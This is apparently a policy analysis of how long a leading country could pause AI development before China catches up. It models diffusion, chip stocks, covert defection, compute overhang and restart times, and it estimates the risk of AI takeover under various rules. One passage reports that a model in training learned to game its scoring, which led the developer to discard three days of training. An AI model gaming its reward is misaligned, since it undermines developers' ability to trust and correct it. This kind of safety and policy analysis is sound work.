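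American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *America First*, an essay written after Kimi K3's release, concludes that the model borrows something from American models, but also credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that American laboratories now use. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) gives examples of American companies that build products on Chinese open models. Gan's formula leaves this out because it includes diffusion only from leader to follower. If Chinese developers kept publishing during an American halt, American companies could study their work and might recover faster than the formula suggests.

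This evidence makes substantial diffusion very likely, but it can't show whether the share is 50% or 80%. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

### A check against computing power

Gan's fuller simulation provides another way to test the one-year estimate, by modeling how fast China could advance with the chips it has. The simulation starts at the "Automated Coder", the point at which AI can automate machine learning engineering. Both countries' research then speeds up as their chip stocks grow and their models help with the work. Returns to compute diminish, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

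Gan fitted this simulation to a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. The fit makes the follower's own research very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. Gan then made the follower more self-reliant, keeping its lag and starting speed the same:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Compute equivalent of follower's own research, relative to leader | Catch-up time |
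|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 months |

China appears to have far more than 1.7%. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, puts it at about seven to one. China would then have 11% to 14% of American compute and could catch up in eight or nine months. For single companies, Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The Chinese company would then have 29% of the American laboratory's compute and could catch up in about seven months.

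The comparison assumes that Chinese developers put as large a share of their compute into research as American ones do, and use it as well. They may not, because Chinese-made chips are less efficient and a company with few chips may need most of them to serve its customers. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, found no strong evidence that DeepSeek or an earlier Kimi model had an advantage in computational efficiency. Even so, the follower's research would have to be very inefficient to bring 11% down to 1.7%. For planning, a year is therefore an optimistic estimate of the time needed to close a six-month lead, and seven to nine months is safer. Both estimates apply at the start of a pause, because the catch-up time shrinks as chip stocks grow.

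If China did catch up, it would not necessarily stay ahead. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower advances from the start and overtakes it. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research is slow. The leader would therefore lose its position permanently only if the follower could do something decisive while ahead, such as disabling the leader's data centres. This result also depends on the 1.7% figure, and a stronger follower would be harder to pass again.

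### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most proposals for American restraint would slow development without halting it. If the leader keeps advancing at speed ν, the gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG. It moves towards a level at which these forces balance:

G* = (ν − a) / δ

If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. In the worked example, the threshold speed is 20% of the leader's old speed.

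The threshold is low, but a leader that stays above it still loses some of its protection, because catch-up time falls as the gap narrows. The table applies Gan's formula to the worked example:

| Leader's speed, relative to before | Catch-up time after one year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 months | stays at 12.0 months |
| 75% | 10.3 months | settles at 9.8 months |
| 50% | 8.2 months | settles at 6.8 months |
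| 25% | 5.1 months | settles at 1.6 months |
| 10% | 2.5 months | follower overtakes after 16 months |
| 0% | 0 | follower overtakes after 12 months |

Suppose a leader runs at a quarter of its old speed for a year, and then a serious accident forces it to stop. It would stay ahead for only about five more months. If restarting took two months, it would have three months to decide, compared with ten if the accident had happened before the slowdown. A leader that slows down now uses up some of the lead it may need for a halt later.

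In the fuller simulation, the leader puts half of its compute into capability research at full speed, but it needs only about 0.86% to stay ahead indefinitely. If it puts 0.5% into capability research and a quarter into safety research, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. The threshold is low because the follower is the same weak one as before. To match a rival that has 1/3.5 of its compute and puts half of that into research, a leader would need about 14% of its own compute.

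The difference matters for actual proposals. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities, well above 0.86% but well below 14%. The group assumes the safety research would add as much capability progress as another 5% of compute, but it also wants companies to publish that research, so Chinese developers could use it too. If Parrack's comparison of individual companies is closer to the truth, such a rule would slowly use up the lead, and the government would eventually have to relax the rule.

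Parrack is nevertheless more confident than Gan that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because he thinks its main advantage is compute. A 3.5-fold compute advantage could make an American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese competitor's at equal capability. American companies could therefore match Chinese research speed with part of their compute, or use twice as much compute for research as China and extend their lead. Either way, they would still have chips left for safety and security. Even at equal capability, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

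He also thinks that a steadier pace might slow progress only a little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is plausible for small slowdowns, but it applies less to a rule that cuts research compute by nine-tenths.

The compute argument is strongest if American companies can act together. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If the largest American company held a quarter of US compute, for example, it would have only a little over twice as much as a pooled Chinese programme.

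### Ways to lengthen catch-up time

Chip controls mainly slow the follower's own research, while better security and limits on distillation reduce diffusion. Both lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up. Under Gan's formula, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either the follower's research speed or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

Larger changes differ more in their effects on catch-up time. In the fuller simulation, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. The last change has a small effect because it doesn't alter the follower's starting speed and slows its research only gradually.

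Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time but does not double it, because the follower's own research closes the last part of the gap either way. The extra time would still be valuable, because it is longer than the two months allowed for restarting in the example above.

These results favour security, but Gan does not model what any of the measures would cost or whether they would work. Limits on distillation would also have to start before a halt, because a company that has already collected billions of tokens from an American model can keep training on them after it loses access. The strictest defence is to keep the best models private or sell them only to selected customers, which reduces revenue.

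Gan's follower also keeps the same research programme whatever the leader does. A real Chinese government that lost access to American models might put more money into its own methods. If that worked, China would depend less on diffusion, and a lead of the same size would not last as long.

Better model security at American companies is also less provocative than chip controls, because it takes away nothing that China was entitled to.

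### Pacing at home while a rival races

Slowing down may still not reduce the danger, even if the leader keeps its lead, because a catastrophe caused by a Chinese system would harm Americans too. Gan estimated the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe, under several rules that bind only the leader. Gan took the starting figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which full-speed development takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top human experts, and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover.

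The results depend on what happens when the first country finishes. In Gan's main case, the danger from both countries then ends, perhaps because the first uses its AI to stop the other's programme. In the alternative case, the second country continues until it finishes too.

| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both continue |
|---|---|---|
| None: both race | 80% | 99% |
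| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, compute goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |

Two of the rules, the risk ceiling and the rule on older models, raise global risk in the main case. Without a follower, the risk from the leader's own AI would fall from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the rule on older models. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable and dangerous. The follower draws close during that time and runs similarly dangerous systems with less safety research behind them. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

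This conflicts directly with the AI Futures Project's advice. The group prefers a risk ceiling, with outside assessors who have employee-level access estimating each company's risk. It wants most of the delay to come late, because the danger is greatest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. In its example, such a regime cuts the risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group also proposes the rule on older models, with a delay of perhaps nine months.

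The disagreement is smaller than it appears in the table. Gan's ceiling stays fixed whatever the follower does, while the AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China sped up. The harm in Gan's simulation also depends on assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. If both countries continue, the ceiling is no worse than racing and the rule on older models is slightly better, though every option is then very dangerous. The AI Futures Project also concedes that spending more of the delay at lower capability levels might be better if companies cannot prevent theft and distillation.

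Gan's result is still a useful warning against relaxing a rule too late. The catch-up time falls as low as 1.5 months under the ceiling and 3.9 months under the rule on older models. A government that waited until then to relax the rule would have almost no room for error, so it would need to set the trigger much earlier, while the lead was still several months long.

The use of the compute freed by a pause also matters, but how much depends on how the race ends. Both pauses in the table stop capability research for 12 months. If the first arrival ends the danger, the global risk is 29% when the compute goes to safety research and 71% when it goes to customers. If both countries continue, the risks are nearly the same, at 94% and 96%. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group offers it as a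 stopgap because auditors could check it easily, whereas safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. In Gan's main case, choosing this pause over one devoted to safety research gives up most of the benefit.

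## Chip stocks, hidden chips and compute growth during a pause

Most of the catch-up times above assume that a follower defects on the first day of a pause. Chip factories will keep running during the pause unless an agreement also stops them, and a follower with more chips can do research faster. Two years into a pause, a leader could have the same lead it started with but less than half as much time to respond to a defection as it had on the first day.

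### Why chips limit the speed of a breakout

AI developers use chips to test new methods, train models and run the models that now do part of the research. A country with more chips can do more of this at once, but the returns diminish because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In Gan's simulation, research speed therefore rises only as the square root of compute.

This rule makes it hard to stop a breakout by taking chips away. A country that loses half its chips still does research at 71% of its old speed, and with 1% of its chips it would work at 10%. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, slows to half speed when a country loses half its centrifuges.

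Gan assumed the square root rule and did not estimate it from data. Parrack's figure of 1.9 times faster research from 3.5 times the compute implies almost the same rule, but it is also a judgement. A small change in the assumed returns has the largest effect for a country with very few chips.

### How many chips each country has

Analysts measure the combined computing capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 units, and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5.

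In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up roughly 3% of the world stock implies a higher total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world stock would reach about 50 million by late 2026. Since 2022, 72% of this compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

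Applying those shares to the totals gives a rough picture in millions of H100-equivalents:

| | Share | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 16 | 36 |
| China | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| World | 100% | 22 | 50 |

The American advantage is about seven to one on these figures, which agrees with Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency and is a little below Parrack's nine to one. China's total is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and at the top of that range smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute. Even so, Epoch AI judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips China would need to narrow the gap significantly.

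Production differs even more than the stocks do. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) equivalent to 2 million H100s, about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

Growth in the world's AI computing capacity has slowed, though it is still very fast. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will also settle near 2.5-fold a year.

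### Horinger and Colossus 2

The gap between the countries' biggest sites is wider than the gap between their total chip stocks. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building and calculated how many megawatts of computing equipment it could cool. They then used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips were inside, and estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

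SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger, mostly because it has more power. Horinger's computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 has between five and six times the power, and its more efficient chips get about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. China's plentiful energy can't close this gap while its chips are scarce and less efficient.

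Horinger is also likely to fall further behind. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double its present size. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One report suggests that Horinger could eventually have up to 50 buildings, but Huawei has not confirmed this.

The national ratio of seven or nine to one is a better guide for estimating a breakout than the 14-to-one ratio between these sites. A very large site helps train one very large model, but much research consists of smaller experiments that developers can spread over many sites.

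### Why the window shrinks while the gap stands still

Gan simulates a pause in which two countries stop all capability research while their chip factories keep running, and the follower stays six months behind the leader. A follower that defects at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frontier. If it defects after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

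The follower has to make the same amount of progress in each case, but it has more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years the follower has 16 times its original capacity and does its own research four times as fast.

The simpler catch-up formula, T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, gives results close to those of the full simulation. δ stays at about 0.13, but the speed of own research doubles each year, so u, the ratio of diffusion to own research, falls from about 3.9 to about 2 after one year and 1 after two. This cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two.

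If the leader needs two months to restart, its response window shrinks from ten months to less than four over those two years. The leader's new chips don't prevent this, because while it is halted, the follower's speed depends on the follower's own chips and on what the follower can copy. The leader's larger chip stock helps only after it restarts, when it can widen its lead again.

The window is shorter still when the follower relies less on copying. Gan ran the simulation for followers that start six months behind but do all their own research:

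| Length of the pause when the follower defects | Follower that relies mostly on copying | No copying, half the leader's compute | No copying, compute equal to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months to make up a six-month lag because it has more chips than the leader had when doing the same research. Its catch-up time also shrinks faster during the pause if it does no copying, because in Gan's model compute growth speeds up research but not copying.

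For a follower that copies nothing, Gan gives an exact formula:

T(d) = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) · e^(−γd) / κ]

L is the follower's lag in months, and d is how long the pause has lasted. κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and it equals the square root of their compute ratio. γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, here ln 2 / 12 because capacity doubles each year.

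With a compute disadvantage of seven or nine to one, κ is 0.38 or 0.33. If China copied nothing, it would then need 10 or 11 months to close a six-month gap at the start of a pause, but only a little over three months two years into the pause. In the later case, if restarting took two months, the United States would have about one month to detect the defection and decide what to do.

The most important assumption behind these figures is that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. The measured rate is now 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the simpler formula gives a catch-up time of 9.3 months after one year and 6.9 after two, compared with 8.2 and 5.1 at fourfold growth. If nobody added chips, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months.

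China's chip stock may also grow faster or slower than the world's. Gan treats growth as fixed in advance, but a pause would probably change it. Companies with no new models to sell might order fewer chips, while a government preparing to defect might order more.

The starting lag and catch-up time are assumptions too. Gan also assumes that full-speed development takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI better than top human experts, but this assumption matters little. When Gan doubled the 18 months, the catch-up time after two years of pause rose only from 5.74 months to 5.80.

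### Open withdrawal

Gan describes the follower as advancing in secret but assumes it runs its full normal research programme on a growing stock of chips. A country could hardly hide all of that, so the falling catch-up times fit an open withdrawal better.

An open withdrawal could be faster than Gan's figures suggest, because the country could pool chips that companies had used separately. Most companies hold only a small part of their country's stock. According to older figures in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a US national project could bring together about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, almost eight times what Colossus 2 has.

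If China gave its best developer ten times as many chips, the square-root rule would make that developer's own research about 3.2 times as fast. In the simpler formula, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about six. After two years of chip growth at Gan's rate, it would fall to about two months, and a leader that needed two months to restart would have no time left. This is close to a worst case, because moving ten times as many chips into one programme takes time, and companies would have to stop serving many of their customers.

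The other side does at least know about an open withdrawal at once, so it has the whole response window to decide and act.

### Covert defection

The speed of a covert programme depends on how many chips the country can hide. Under Plan A, an agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would locate all existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and many of the others could be traced through sales records.

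The group also estimated how much AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it prepared well and started a year before the agreement. The median estimate is roughly 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. The group found this hard to forecast, and its members had differing intuitions.

These percentages refer to different totals. Astral Codex Ten considers a China that has hidden 1.5% of its own compute. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so 0.5% of the world's total is about 5% of China's, more than three times the 1.5% in that scenario. With today's stocks, 0.5% of the world's compute would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or three times the capacity of Horinger. xAI, a leading American laboratory, had about 660,000 at the end of 2025. A covert programme of this size could therefore do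 serious research, though it would have much less compute than a leading company.

The table shows how much hiding slows a follower. The figures are this report's own calculations, which use Gan's formula and assume constant research speeds, a six-month lead and a normal catch-up time of 12 months.

| Share of China's chips in use | Speed of own research | Catch-up time if copying continues as before | Catch-up time if copying slows equally |
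|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (open withdrawal) | 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 14% (top of the AI Futures Project's range) | 37% | 18 months | 32 months |
| 5% (its median) | 22% | 22 months | 54 months |
| 1.5% (Astral Codex Ten's case) | 12% | 26 months | 98 months |
| 1% (bottom of the range) | 10% | 28 months | 120 months |

In the last row, for example, cutting compute to a hundredth reduces China's own research to a tenth. This raises the ratio u from 3.9 to 39, so the time China needs is ln(40) / 0.13, or about 28 months. If China lost 99% of its chips, it would therefore need only a little more than twice as long.

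That result is hard to believe because the formula keeps copying at full speed however few chips the follower has. A follower needs chips to distil a model, reproduce a published method and train its own system with it. A country left with only 1% of its chips could still read all the leader's published papers, but it could use far fewer of the methods in them.

The last column makes the opposite assumption, that copying slows as much as research does. With 1% of the chips, catching up then takes ten years, compared with about 25 years with no copying at all. The actual time is probably between those in the two columns, since reading and planning need few chips but training needs many. A country that stole the leader's best model would be an exception, because it would need enough chips to run the model but would not have to repeat the training.

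The AI Futures Project's own conclusion is closer to the last column. Astral Codex Ten reports its estimate that a covert programme with the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage is a more distant goal than reaching a halted leader's frontier, so the two results are consistent. A government worried about a dangerous but limited capability, such as cyberattack, should plan for the shorter times.

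The results also depend on the rule assumed for the returns to compute. If 1% of the chips gave 25% of normal research speed, the catch-up time with full copying would be 21 months instead of 28. If they gave 4%, it would be 35 months. A programme may also need to be a minimum size to train a frontier model at all, and a smooth formula leaves out any such threshold.

New chips can matter more than existing ones. If the hidden stock stays the same size, a covert programme is no faster in the second year of a pause than in the first. But if China could keep diverting 1% of a total that grows at Gan's rate, the 28 months would fall to about 18 for a programme that began two years into the pause. Checking where new chips go therefore protects the response window for longer than a single search for existing chips.

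At the group's median estimate, the leader has 22 months under covert defection and 12 under open withdrawal. If restarting takes two months, the leader can use any finding that arrives in the first 20 months of covert defection. A longer pause makes open withdrawal faster but does not speed up covert defection that relies on a fixed stock of hidden chips, so the difference widens.

A country could also combine the two, working in secret first and withdrawing openly once it is close. Suppose China works for a year with 5% of its chips and then brings in the rest. It would need less than four more months if copying had continued as before, or about nine if copying had slowed with research. A leader that discovers secret work should therefore not assume it has the rest of the 22 months. The discovery might also lead the other side to withdraw.

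### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is computing capacity that countries build during a pause but do not use for capability research. Once the pause ends, they can use all of it, so progress is faster than before the pause.

In Gan's model, the 18 months of full-speed development that follow the Automated Coder shrink to 11.2 after a one-year pause at the start, and to 6.5 after a two-year pause. The two-year pause therefore delays the end of this period by only about 12 months. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability gain, which would take about 1.4 months instead of three.

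The pause can still be useful because safety research can continue during it. Gan estimates that a two-year pause by both sides, with safety research throughout, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though compute keeps growing. This assumes that the agreement holds and that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the second country also runs its programme to the end, the estimated risk is 79% with the pause and 99% with a race.

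The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants countries to keep building compute under an agreement. It expects the world to need some further progress during a slowdown, because more capable AI can help with safety research. That progress can come from better algorithms or more chips. Algorithms would probably leak to covert programmes, whereas inspectors can count and guard chips. Extra chips would also let developers choose designs that are safer but less efficient, such as models that reason in readable text.

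A large open stock of chips also makes a hidden one less important. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, while a covert programme has about 500,000. The open effort has 200 times as much compute for research, which by the square-root rule makes it about 14 times as fast as the covert one.

The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A because the extra chips would be dangerous if the agreement failed. The group accepts that a collapse could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. One member estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Another estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert programme overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force a response. If those guesses are about right, building more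 chips guards against the less likely failure but makes the more likely one worse. The group proposes putting new data centres where their owners can easily destroy them if the agreement collapses, so its case for building depends on the data centres actually being destroyed.

More chips also make inspection harder. Inspectors today would have to account for 99.8% of the world's compute to rule out a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, they would have to account for 99.95%.

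An agreement could instead limit the number of chips, with less emphasis on algorithms. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this would be easier to enforce and would reduce the overhang. A chip limit would also keep the catch-up time after an open withdrawal from shrinking. But hidden chips would matter more. A covert programme with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, but it might gain a great deal if other countries had dismantled their chip industries.

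## Idle data centres and the time needed to restart

The response windows above assume that a halted leader needs two months to return to full speed. No country has restarted a halted national AI programme, so this figure is a guess. Recent company records do show how long the separate steps take.

The longer a leader needs to restart, the shorter its pause can safely be. In Gan's model, a pause is safe only while catch-up time exceeds restart time by at least some minimum window in which monitoring can still find a defection. If that minimum is four months and restarting takes two, catch-up time has to stay above six months, which on Gan's figures it does for about the first 23 months of a pause. If restarting takes five months, catch-up time has to stay above nine, and the pause becomes unsafe after about ten months.

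### The steps of a restart

Restart time is counted from the political decision. Heinonen's estimate that the IAEA's board would need a week or two to take formal action on Iran is a rough guide to how long that decision could take. Companies can stop faster if they have agreed a rule in advance. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority safety alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they should pause the activity. Resuming is slower. After its July incident, OpenAI examined each halted workload individually before letting it continue.

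A company can move chips from one kind of work to another in as little as a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model, on 7 August. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Those figures imply that Astra-class training had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI measured, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

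Transfers between companies take a little longer. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 chips. It expected access within the month, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June.

Power and cooling cause no delay if the owner has kept them connected and working, but repairs and replacements can. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 lost about a quarter of its capacity for seven weeks in 2025 when its operator replaced much of the cooling. An empty hall takes much longer to bring into use. Epoch AI normally assumes that it takes 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install racks of chips, connect the network and begin operating.

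Data and code also need work after a pause. Much current training uses "environments", practice tasks with automatic scoring, which developers must maintain as models and software change. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month in April, rebuilt the software behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic had its whole staff available and a system already in daily use, so a company returning after a two-year pause would probably need longer. Half-trained models are easier to preserve. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its scoring, and resumed from a saved copy.

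Restart time doesn't include training runs, which are part of full-speed work, but a government that wants a better model also has to wait for a run to finish. According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024), the main training stage took a little under two months on about 2,000 chips. Larger developers use far more chips but also train far larger models.

Testing took about four weeks in one recent case. OpenAI found the first evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities on 7 August and released the model on 3 September. Amodei has suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next one. That would make this step two or three times as long.

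| Step | Evidence | Duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Heinonen's estimate for the IAEA board | 1 to 2 weeks | preparatory work, if the law allows it |
| Moving chips within a company | OpenAI, August 2026 | about 1 week | work on power, data and code |
| Moving chips between companies | Colossus 1, May 2026 | under 4 weeks | work on data and code |
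| Replacing cooling | Colossus 1, autumn 2025 | about 7 weeks | work on data and code |
| Fitting out an empty hall | Epoch AI's standard allowance | 5 months | work on data and code |
| Rebuilding data and code | Anthropic, April 2026 | about 1 month | work on chips, power and cooling |
| Training run | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | just under 2 months | some testing |
| Testing before release | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | about 4 weeks | the end of training |

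Different people work on chips, cooling and code at the same time, so the restart takes as long as the slowest of the three. If the chips are already running, the slowest is the code, which takes about a month. If the cooling needs replacing, the restart takes closer to two months, and if the halls are empty, it takes about five. Two months is therefore a reasonable assumption for a leader that has maintained its data centres. Training and testing a new model would then take about three more months.

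### How long a new data centre takes

Colossus 1 is still the fastest-built frontier data centre known. Work began on 24 April 2024 in a former Electrolux building, and by 2 September the site had 100,000 H100 chips and 139 megawatts to power them. Finke based a proposed notice period on this record of about four months and on the fastest plan for a gigawatt site, 12 months.

That plan was for Colossus 2, and the site has since missed it by a few months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the stages from satellite images and company filings:

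| Date | Months since land clearing | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 15 to 16 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 24 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

The planned gigawatt included power for cooling and other equipment, for which Epoch AI usually adds about 40% at a company like this one. On that basis, Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after work began. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of one to 3.6 years for the sites it tracked, so Colossus 2 was still one of the quickest.

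Ordinary projects are slower, even at a tenth of that size. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a major operator typically needs 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and the ten countries compared do not include China. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its site at Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

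In an emergency, a government could waive permits and give one site priority for scarce equipment. Even then, a leader that had to build data centres from nothing would probably not finish before a follower caught up, since catching up takes about seven to 12 months at the start of a pause and less time later. But the United States would keep its existing data centres if it halted development, so it would need new ones only to match chips that China had added during the pause.

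### Three ways to hold capacity

A country can keep its chips busy serving customers with existing models. The stopgap pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would require companies to use all their compute this way. Restarting would take about a month, because the chips, power and cooling would all be in daily use.

The rule also lets companies keep earning income from their chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. If every company moved its research chips into serving customers at once, prices would fall, but the companies would still earn more than if the chips sat idle.

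Such a rule has loopholes. A company could generate training data before the rule took effect and store it. Its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. It could also have an outside firm produce training data with the company's models and send the results back. The AI Futures Project proposes forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, with auditors inside each company to check. A stockpile of data would also shorten the restart, so it could be useful to a company whether it obeyed the rule or planned to break it.

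The second option is to switch the chips off. The AI Futures Project thinks if countries agreed on an international pause without preparing for it, they might each have to shut down most of their chips for a time, because a customers-only rule could be hard to set up both quickly and robustly. A well-maintained site could restart in one to two months.

This option is expensive. The owner of a 100-megawatt site would give up nearly $200 million a month in revenue and save less than $10 million in electricity. At the same rate, switching off a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost nearly $2 billion a month. The equipment also loses value while idle. Owners usually replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a two-year pause would use up one to two thirds of their useful life. They lose value mostly because better chips arrive, so the loss would be smaller if an agreement also stopped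 chip production.

A country can also refrain from building data centres. This is much cheaper than leaving a finished site idle, because the owner has not yet bought the chips, which are the most expensive part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delaying a 100-megawatt site by a year costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Leaving a finished site idle for a year would lose more than $2 billion in revenue. No chips age during the delay, but the site must be built before work can restart.

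A rival watching from outside would learn different things in each case. Epoch AI notes that estimates from satellite images give the power a site's chips could use, not the power they actually use. A single site may also run many kinds of work, and a data centre that serves customers looks the same from above as one that trains models. A site that is switched off is easier to check, because working chips give off heat that thermal cameras can detect. Construction is the easiest to see, because it takes months and low-resolution images of most sites are available about every three days.

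| | Restart time | Cost per 100 MW | Loss from ageing chips | What a rival sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve customers | about 1 month | earns up to $200 million a month | normal, covered by revenue | a working site, but not what it is working on |
| Switch off | 1 to 2 months | forgoes up to $200 million a month | a third to two-thirds of useful life in two years | a cold site, and heat when it restarts |
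| Don't build | 4 months at best, usually 1 to 2 years | about $550 million for a year's delay | none | empty land, then months of construction |

The faster a country can restart, the less warning its rival gets. For a state slowing down on its own, using the chips to serve customers is clearly the best choice, since it brings in income, allows a faster restart and doesn't require a rival's trust. In an agreement between rivals, serving customers works only if inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Without those checks, switching the chips off costs more but gives the other side something it can verify. If the chip stock keeps growing, both options leave a compute overhang, which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calls "dry tinder".

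### The pauses of summer 2026

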